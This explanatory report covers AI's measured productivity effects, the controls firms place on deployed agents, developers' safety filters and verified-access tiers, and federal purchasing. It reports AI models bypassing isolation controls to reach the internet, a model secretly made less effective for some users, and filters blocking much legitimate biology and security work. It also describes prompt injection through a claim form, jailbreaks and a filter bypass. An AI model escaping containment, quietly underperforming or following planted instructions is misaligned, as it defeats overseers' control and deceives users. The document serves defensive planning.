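Researchers have measured AI's effect on particular jobs in dozens of studies, many of which Imas summarises. One of the largest, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a Fortune 500 software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it. Workers with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and in some cases did slightly worse work.

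Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials of AI coding assistants at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with nearly 5,000 developers in total. Developers with an assistant completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). But the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output was probably trial and error.

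METR, an organisation that tests AI models, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed that AI had sped them up by 20%. The trial included only 16 people and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how today's agents perform. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is more worrying, because so much of the evidence on AI's benefits consists of people's own estimates.

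The gains also depend heavily on the task. In a 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those consultants finished 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without AI, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. Newer models can do more, but workers still have to guess which tasks a model can do well.

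Using AI for quick results may also leave workers with weaker skills later. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the time it saved was not statistically significant. Those who asked the AI for explanations scored higher than those who had it do the whole task.

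### Gains for whole firms

Studies of whole firms find much smaller gains. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity over the past three years. Over 90% reported no effect on headcount, according to AI News (2026). Executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three years.

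Baslandze and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance chiefs about revenue and staffing, and estimated that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs thought the gains were considerably larger. They might be seeing benefits that have yet to turn into sales, as the researchers suggest, or they might be overestimating the gains, as METR's developers did.

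The highest estimate Imas lists for ordinary firms comes from a European study by Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), which found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. The study used data on more than 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024. Because successful firms may buy more AI anyway, it matched each European firm to comparable American ones and used AI adoption among the American firms to estimate the effect. Each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 percentage points to the gain. Much of the period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate covers older kinds of AI as well as language models.

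Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to their staff records. Firms that spent most on AI grew their employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%, while light spenders saw no significant change. However, firms that were about to expand may have bought more AI, and two of the three researchers work for Ramp, whose customers supplied the data. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 62 million workers and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that had hired people to bring in generative AI. The samples differ, since Ramp's customers lean towards young technology companies, which may be growing for other reasons.

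### Why large task gains become small ones

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Suppose AI cuts the time for a task by 25%, about what the BCG consultants saved. If the task fills a fifth of a worker's week, the worker saves 5% of their time. If a quarter of the firm's staff do that kind of work, the firm saves 1.25% of its total hours. If half of those hours go into extra output and the rest go to longer breaks or more careful checking, output rises by about 0.6%. That is too small to see in the accounts of most companies, because their sales change by more than that in an ordinary year.

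The steps that a model doesn't speed up can also limit the gain. A developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for a colleague to review it, and the colleague now has more to read. The time saved on one step increases output only if the firm also changes the others. Building AI into a process should therefore bring a larger return than having staff use it in their existing work, although it takes longer and costs more.

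That reorganisation can make a firm look worse at first, because the time staff spend on training and new procedures counts as a cost before the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a line that dips before it climbs. The explanation is plausible and has support from earlier technologies, but people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result, since a firm that wasted its money looks the same for a while as one in the dip.

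Trials also somewhat overstate the gains from AI. Researchers usually choose a task with a measurable result, give participants a tool and show them how to use it. Ordinary workers decide when to use AI, and may pick the wrong tasks or use it very little. A firm's gains also may not reach its workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no effect of chatbots on pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates rule out effects above 2%, but firms could still have produced more with the same hours and pay.

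Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and argued that AI was partly responsible. Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted this, now agrees that AI may be contributing. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, by contrast, had projected that AI would add only 0.01 percentage points to a related measure of productivity growth that year. National figures can't isolate AI's effect because they also reflect everything else that changed.

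Nearly all of this research also covers a time when firms bought far less AI than they do now. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If the newer agents have changed what companies can produce, the evidence will be in their 2026 accounts, which most have yet to close.

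## The controls a business places on the models it uses

Suppose a home insurer builds an agent on a closed model to read claims, draft letters to customers and make small payments. The insurer has to decide who may use the agent, what data it may send to the developer, which systems it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. It also has to keep records, cap spending and check the results. The developer's contract governs the data on the developer's machines and limits what the developer owes if something goes wrong.

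### Approved tools and sign-in

The insurer starts with a list of approved tools and company accounts for using them. OpenAI offers business customers single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their ordinary work account, so employees who leave lose access to the model along with that account. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may read and delete what staff write, and the employer must get any consent this requires.

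The type of account also determines which contract applies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid Anthropic from training models on customers' content. They do not cover consumer accounts, so different terms apply when a claims handler pastes a file into a personal Claude account.

Some staff probably do this sort of thing, since the Census survey suggests that workers in some firms use AI that the firm has not formally adopted. Software makers can also add AI to a product that a firm has already approved. Brandon Dixon, a co-founder of the security company Ent, told MeriTalk that human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after it gained Meta's AI assistant. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the assistant. Dixon sells protection against such mistakes, but his story is plausible, and it suggests that the insurer should recheck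 its approved tools when they change.

### What happens to the data

The insurer should send the agent only the information needed for the task. The agent can recommend a payment without seeing the customer's bank details, because the payment system can look them up from the claim number.

The developer usually keeps a copy of the data it receives, even though it doesn't train on that data. By default, OpenAI stores API prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the standard period for API data. Both companies make exceptions to meet legal duties and enforce their rules.

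Customers with sensitive data can apply for "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store prompts and replies after returning the answer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement does not cover uploaded files, code that runs on Anthropic's machines, connectors to outside services, agents that Anthropic hosts, or the chat products for teams and enterprises. If the insurer's agent uses one of these features, the API will usually accept the request and Anthropic will store the data under that feature's rules, so the insurer has to make sure its agent avoids them. An account set up for HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, instead rejects most requests that use a feature the HIPAA arrangement doesn't cover. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

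In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, and required 30 days of storage on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own use of the models and that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt them.

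The developers then looked for a way to monitor customers without holding their text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests but tells OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar system that lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse and stolen credentials and sends warnings to the customer's staff. In both systems, the developer's software still reads the traffic, but its employees do not need to.

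While Anthropic phases in its system, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal business applications, but Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw this option. OpenAI can also end zero retention on particular models for a given customer after written notice. The insurer should therefore decide in advance what it would do if the terms changed.

Some customers also need their data to stay in a particular country. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region, and charges 10% extra for models released since March 5, 2026. It both stores and processes data within the region in the United States and Europe, but promises only storage in Britain, Canada and Japan. Account and billing data can still leave the region. A company that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock also has to check Amazon's retention rules, because Amazon handles the data.

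### What the agent may do

To request a $240 payment on a claim, the model returns a call to the payment tool with the claim number and amount. The insurer's software checks the call and passes it to the payment system only if the claim is open, nobody has already paid it and the amount is below a limit, say $300.

The limit has to be in that software rather than in the model's instructions, because a model can misread its instructions, and whoever fills out a claim form could add a line telling the agent to approve the maximum.

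Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a general case for such limits in an essay on October 10, 2026. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) reports his argument that engineers can often trace what ordinary software does to particular lines of code, but cannot always explain why a model acted as it did. He therefore argued that companies should treat a model like an insider who might go wrong, assume that it could be compromised, and control it even when they cannot predict what it will do. In Nadella's words, they should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that is allowed to recommend a transaction but not to approve or execute it.

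Nadella wrote after OpenAI's models had bypassed isolation controls and reached the internet during security tests, and after Anthropic had reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Microsoft sells infrastructure to companies that use AI, so it probably gains if they spend more on controls around the models.

The insider comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit trusted staff. Many insurers would not let one handler both approve a large claim and pay it. But a model needs tighter limits than a person, because it has no equivalent of the fear of dismissal or prosecution that restrains a dishonest employee. A fault in the model can also affect every claim at once, while a bad handler affects only their own claims.

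Access to information is harder to limit than payments, because an AI system's answer can be more sensitive than any of the documents it draws on. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical military example. An AI system has maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer would be an assessment of the force's weak points, which no single file contained.

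The insurer has the same problem. Its agent could use fire and flood claims, addresses and hotel bills to list the houses that are empty. Limiting the agent to the claim it is working on would prevent this, but would also stop it from spotting the same damage claimed twice. The insurer could check for duplicate claims with a separate tool that only its fraud team can use.

### Approval, records and spending

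Requiring a person to approve everything would defeat the purpose of the agent. If the insurer handles 400 claims a day and 300 lead to payments below $300, spending two minutes checking each of those payments would take ten hours of staff time a day. It makes more sense for staff to approve only larger payments, refusals and any payment to a recently changed bank account. The insurer also needs a limit on the total paid per claim, because otherwise the agent could pay $2,900 on one claim without approval by making ten payments of $290.

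Nadella suggests having a second, different model check high-impact recommendations, but acknowledges that this can't catch every error the two models share. The essay also calls for an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. For the insurer, the most reliable brake is cutting the agent's access to the payment system, because that works however the model behaves.

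The insurer needs a record of each claim that shows what the agent read, what it asked to do, which rule allowed it and who approved it. The insurer's own software should write this record, because a model's explanation of its actions may be wrong. Anthropic also stores a business customer's activity feed for six years and, by default, keeps transcripts of agent sessions on staff computers for the same period. But its compliance tool does not capture those sessions when zero retention applies, so a company that asks Anthropic to store nothing has to keep the records itself.

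The insurer needs a spending limit for each claim as well as for each team. An agent that takes 30 steps on a claim and sends 40,000 tokens each time uses 1.2 million input tokens, which cost $4.80 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5 quoted earlier. At that rate, 400 claims a day cost $1,920 before output charges and discounts. An agent stuck in a loop could take 1,000 steps on one claim, at a cost of $160. The insurer could stop it after 60 steps, when it has cost about $10, and pass the claim to a person. A monthly team budget would catch the loop much later, and might then halt work on every other claim.

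Spending limits also reduce the damage from stolen credentials. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for the fees, so the insurer could owe fees for a thief's use of its credentials.

Staff should check a random sample of finished claims. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 has a 37% chance of finding no errors. With 300 claims, the chance falls to about 5%. The insurer should also keep a set of difficult test claims, including some with hidden instructions, and run them again whenever the developer changes or replaces the model.

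### Connected software as a way in

An insurer can control its agent well and still lose data through another supplier. In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Cathedral's researchers attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success, then used AI agents to attack other companies' products that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and internal Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

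Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it reconnected the affected services only after their makers confirmed the repairs.

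Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger the intrusion posed to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had money at stake. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) notes that Cathedral sells security services to the American government and companies, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic filed publicly for its stock market listing on October 26, the day the Washington Post published the story.

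Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and gave the most useful outside opinion. Stamos thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better, but also called connected software a huge problem for every company. Cognition was among the customers that publicly endorsed Anthropic's new monitoring system, so Stamos had no obvious reason to be harsh. The two sides agree on the route, which matters more to an ordinary business than their dispute over national security.

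The insurer's agent might connect to claims software, email and a document store, each from a different supplier. A flaw in any of them could expose the files, even if the model works as intended. The insurer can limit each connection to the records it needs, remove unused connections and include suppliers' software in its security tests. Under OpenAI's terms, customers use connected apps at their own risk, and OpenAI is not responsible for data once it passes to a third-party app.

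### Who pays for a mistake

If an insurer's AI agent overpays 5,000 claims by $200 each, the insurer loses $1 million. OpenAI's terms, updated on November 13, 2026, make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for anything those agents do for them, including making payments. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs are fit for use, with human review where appropriate, and provides its service "as is".

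Even if the insurer could show that Anthropic was at fault, the standard terms limit damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. At $1,920 a day for 250 working days, the insurer could recover at most $480,000. The only exception to the cap is for indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues, so the cap would apparently also apply if Anthropic leaked the insurer's claim files. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, OpenAI's 2026 business agreement also ties its cap to 12 months of spending.

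The indemnities mainly concern intellectual property. If a third party sues the insurer because a letter drafted by Claude copies protected text, Anthropic will defend the case and pay any judgment, unless the claim arises from the insurer's own changes to the letter or from material the insurer supplied. In return, the insurer must defend Anthropic against claims over the data it sends and over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

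Anthropic can also end the contract with 30 days' notice, or suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its usage policy. Anthropic owes nothing for losses during a suspension, so the insurer needs enough trained staff to process claims without the agent.

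## The limits developers place on their customers

An insurer can decide what its claims agent may do, but the model's developer sets other limits that the insurer cannot change. These limits matter most in security work. Staff at the bank described earlier want a closed model to search the bank's payment software for flaws, but a thief who had stolen the code would send much the same request. The developer has to tell the two apart from the request's text and what it knows about the account.

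### From request to answer

Every customer agrees to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. OpenAI adds a Cyber Abuse Policy for members of its cybersecurity programme, which bans breaking into or disrupting computer systems, as well as ordinary security work done with malicious intent or without permission. A policy can't prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to act against a customer who breaks it.

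Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some users try to get around this training with unusual prompts, called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers use filters, which they call classifiers, to catch what a model's training misses. These smaller AI models check the conversation as it happens and block the main model when a request or reply looks dangerous. When a filter on Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. The older model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

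Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and OpenAI uses more context when monitoring them. Two customers can therefore send the same words and get different replies. OpenAI did not publish its criteria for the rating in *Path to Astra*, so customers have no way to check their rating.

Developers also search the stored traffic described in the last section for misuse. A customer whose requests form a suspicious pattern can lose access weeks after the model answered them.

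Astra also has filters that guard against the model itself rather than the customer. They read its reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and let the task continue. In the API, the task stops. If the bank runs an agent overnight through the API, staff may find the job half-finished in the morning, so the bank's software has to be able to resume or undo the work.

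### How the filters sort requests

In 2026 Anthropic published the categories its security filters for Fable 5 were trained to recognise. The filters should block everything in the prohibited category, which includes ransomware, destroying data and sabotaging power or water systems, because such work helps attackers far more than defenders. They should allow benign work, such as debugging, fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

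The categories in between are harder. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses. The testers break in, raise their own privileges and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), just as a criminal would. Anthropic calls this high-risk dual use and had Fable 5 block it, because the legitimate version differs from the criminal one only in who is doing it and whether they have permission, and a filter that reads text cannot verify either.

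Anthropic lets customers use Fable to find some flaws. It treats searches for flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk, and allows many of them. It tries to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. The bank's request could involve either kind, and the bank would most want the strongest model to find the second kind.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

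Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate filter would mostly block legitimate requests. Suppose a filter screens a million security requests, 100 of them from attackers. If it catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

### How often legitimate work is blocked

Anthropic has published how often its filters intervene, but not how often they are wrong. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives the average rate at launch in June 2026 as under 5% of sessions. That average includes people who use Claude for email and spreadsheets and never trigger the filters, so a security team or a biology laboratory would have triggered them far more often.

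The limits affected biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which affected both researchers and people asking about their own lab results. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained filter had cut these blocks by about 85%. Everyday health questions and clinical work benefited most. Anthropic still routed requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

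Anthropic's cybersecurity blocks increased in the summer and then decreased. At the end of June, the company added a filter to close a gap that outside researchers had found, and warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. In September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again, by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology compared with Fable 5.1. If the second cybersecurity cut applied to the level left by the first, a user who had 100 of these blocks in the summer would now have about 16.

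Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, although they block less than half as much in total. If so, most of the blocks under 5.1 resulted from a cruder filter and added no protection.

Anthropic has lost some goodwill over the blocks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. Customers who pay for the strongest model and get an answer from an older one may also have to check which model answered.

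OpenAI similarly warned that its checks on Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Tasks unrelated to security and long-running agents could also trigger them. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run. It did not publish a rate of wrongful blocks with the warning, so a company planning to use Astra would have to measure the interruptions in its own trial.

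Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes a limit at Fable 5's launch that customers could not see. For some requests for help with developing AI models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic made Fable less effective without telling the user, instead of refusing or switching to another model. Customers can work around a block they can see, but here a customer with a legitimate project might have blamed its own instructions or data for the poor results. Anthropic reversed course within days.

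### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic relaxes these safeguards for Mythos, which it offers to vetted customers. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

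Fable and Mythos perform nearly identically on most work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. The extra access makes more difference in security work. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off.

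Customers of the Claude Enterprise plan can also get some of this ability without joining a verified access programme. According to Help Net Security, they can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. That may be enough for the bank in the example.

### Who qualifies

A bank that wants its own staff to direct the model has to apply for verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

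| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Anthropic, usually in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Anthropic, with a two-week target that it is currently missing |
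| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic in collaboration with the US government, with no set time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on Astra | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved business and enterprise organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models | OpenAI |

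The bank's security team could confirm suspected flaws under Defense Access if the bank verified its identity as a business, described its security work and attested to certain controls, such as replacing its API keys at least every seven days. The bank would need Red Team Access to write exploits against its own payment software. It would have to document its security programme, name the testing team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's competence, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Testing the systems that move money between banks could require Specialized Access, which brings the government into the review.

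These conditions favour large organisations. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and shows proof of recent work. Individual researchers cannot get beyond the first tier. The vetting makes sense because the higher tiers permit work that looks just like a real attack, but it means that a skilled person working alone gets less help than a mediocre team at a big company.

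Every tier of Anthropic's programme lets customers work on their own systems. It also lets them look for and report flaws in other companies' systems, if they work independently and follow the rules of the scheme that invites such reports. Work for clients needs further approval. A security firm must register each Claude-based service it wants to offer, and its staff must review the work before the client sees it. Anthropic does not yet accept products whose users can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and sends companies that serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

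Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The Stack reported that the tier covered frontier general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at launch. Members now get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, or on Astra. Defenders with Blue access therefore have to choose between the newest model and the one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals on Astra for Blue members.

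Neither programme lifts every limit. Anthropic's, for example, bans mass data destruction and physical damage in every tier. It also does not relax the company's biology safeguards, and life scientists apply to a separate programme for that. Both companies warn that approved members may still find legitimate requests blocked.

### Refusals and appeals

Neither company's guide to its programme describes an appeal to an independent reviewer. A customer whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. In the meantime, it keeps any lower tier it qualified for. OpenAI lets applicants retry identity verification only if the system offers another attempt, and its support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

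Customers can contest blocked requests more easily. An approved customer who thinks OpenAI's filters have blocked clearly defensive work can send the error message and a short description of the task to its support team.

Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access after approval, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a company using the API adds more people than a higher tier allows, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

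OpenAI removed some individual members' access to Daybreak Blue after it found a fault in its own verification process. It apologised but required them to apply again, with no guarantee of being readmitted. An independent security researcher could have lost the tool in the middle of a project without having broken any rule.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

Developers can also change or withdraw models that customers have already built on. Anthropic's June filter changed overnight how Fable handled ordinary coding, though the model kept the same name. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of its specialised security models, from the API on February 1, 2027, and has told customers to move to another model before then. The replacement may refuse different requests or make different mistakes.

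Some developers also restrict access by location or ownership. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned by firms based in countries where it does not sell its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so an American company could lose access to Claude if a Chinese firm bought a majority stake in it.

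On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Fable came back on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Mythos returned first to a limited set of American organisations that the government had approved.

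An American business with no foreign staff therefore lost access to its model for nearly three weeks through no fault of its own. Such interruptions seem more likely for models with stronger abilities in security or biology, so a business that depends on such a model should keep a weaker one ready as a substitute.

### How well the safeguards hold

The June order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's new filter blocked that technique in more than 99% of attempts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

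Anthropic also argued that the bypass had revealed little because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. These included Kimi K2.7, an earlier relative of the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison is the right one, because a filter on a closed model protects the public only to the extent that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

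No developer expects its filters to be perfect, and Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks hard to achieve and narrow in effect, so that an attacker who gets one answer cannot use the same trick for everything else. Anthropic had found no evidence of the most severe kind of jailbreak when it reported on Fable 5.1. That finding is only as reliable as the search behind it, since the most capable attackers have no reason to report what they find.

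In spring 2026, before Fable 5 and Astra came out, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable harmful information from each. However, MeriTalk (2026) reports that the office agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance.

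## How federal agencies buy and use the models

A federal agency that wants to use a closed model has to follow the government's rules on buying and security as well as the developer's limits. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, sets the general rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates prices and contract terms that other agencies can use.

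### From a need to an order

If a benefits agency wants a model to summarise case files and draft letters, for example, two OMB memoranda from April 2025 apply. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to speed up their use of AI, appoint a chief AI officer, publish a list of their AI uses every year, and take extra precautions where AI affects people's rights or safety. In M-25-22, on buying AI, OMB told them to keep control of government data, stop suppliers from training on non-public data without consent, and avoid contracts that make it hard to change supplier.

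GSA's guide *Buy SI* (SI is the government's new name for AI) advises agencies to start with the problem they want to solve and then try out products with a small group of staff. The benefits agency could do this on USAi, a platform that GSA opened in August 2025 for testing AI tools. GSA charges a platform fee and passes on the cost of use. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Library of Congress has its own sandbox, where staff test proposed applications and drop the unworkable ones. At the event MeriTalk covered, Fred Millon of OpenAI advised government staff to learn on familiar tasks whose results they can check themselves. The benefits agency's caseworkers might start with old case files they already know well.

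The agency's cloud suppliers must also have FedRAMP security authorisation or be in the process of getting it. Under FedRAMP, a supplier shows that its service meets a standard set of security controls, and agencies can reuse that result instead of each assessing the service from scratch. The requirements rise with the harm a breach could do, from Low to Moderate to High. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that Claude for Government became generally available on September 30, 2026 with a High authorisation, so agencies can use it for sensitive unclassified work. Agencies can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which both have environments authorised at that level.

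An official at the benefits agency must also sign an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. FedRAMP covers the supplier's service, but the agency decides how to connect the model to its case system and who may use it. GSA advises agencies to build on approvals that other agencies have already given. None of this security work shows whether the model summarises a case file correctly, so the agency must test that itself.

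The agency would normally order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts whose terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025. The agency often buys from a reseller that holds the schedule contract. The first Claude offer, for example, was available only through Carahsoft. Under the newer deals, agencies can also buy directly from the developer, and OpenAI's deal covers purchases through cloud marketplaces.

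Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* describes limits that administrators can set on each staff group's spending and choice of models, and a log of administrative actions. The usage data an agency can export shows only how much staff used Claude, so the agency can answer auditors' questions without moving sensitive material. The conversations stay on the agency's own devices, and an inspector who wants to know what staff asked the model would need those devices or copies the agency had made.

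### From a dollar an agency to a metered bill

GSA started OneGov in April 2025 to bargain for discounts by treating the whole government as one customer. That August, GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. Anthropic matched that price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for Government at $0.47. Some later reports give the Claude price as $1 per user, but GSA announced it as $1 per agency. Even at $1 per user, 10,000 seats would have cost $10,000, compared with $2.4 million a year at the $20 a month that a small business pays for a ChatGPT seat with annual billing.

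The developers were giving the product away to win customers, and the offers had end dates. OpenAI's ended on September 30, 2026. Anthropic's was due to end on August 10 but lasted until October 31. Google extended its offer in September and again in November, as FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports. By late November, GSA listed these prices:

| Product | Price | Ends | Who may buy |
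|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
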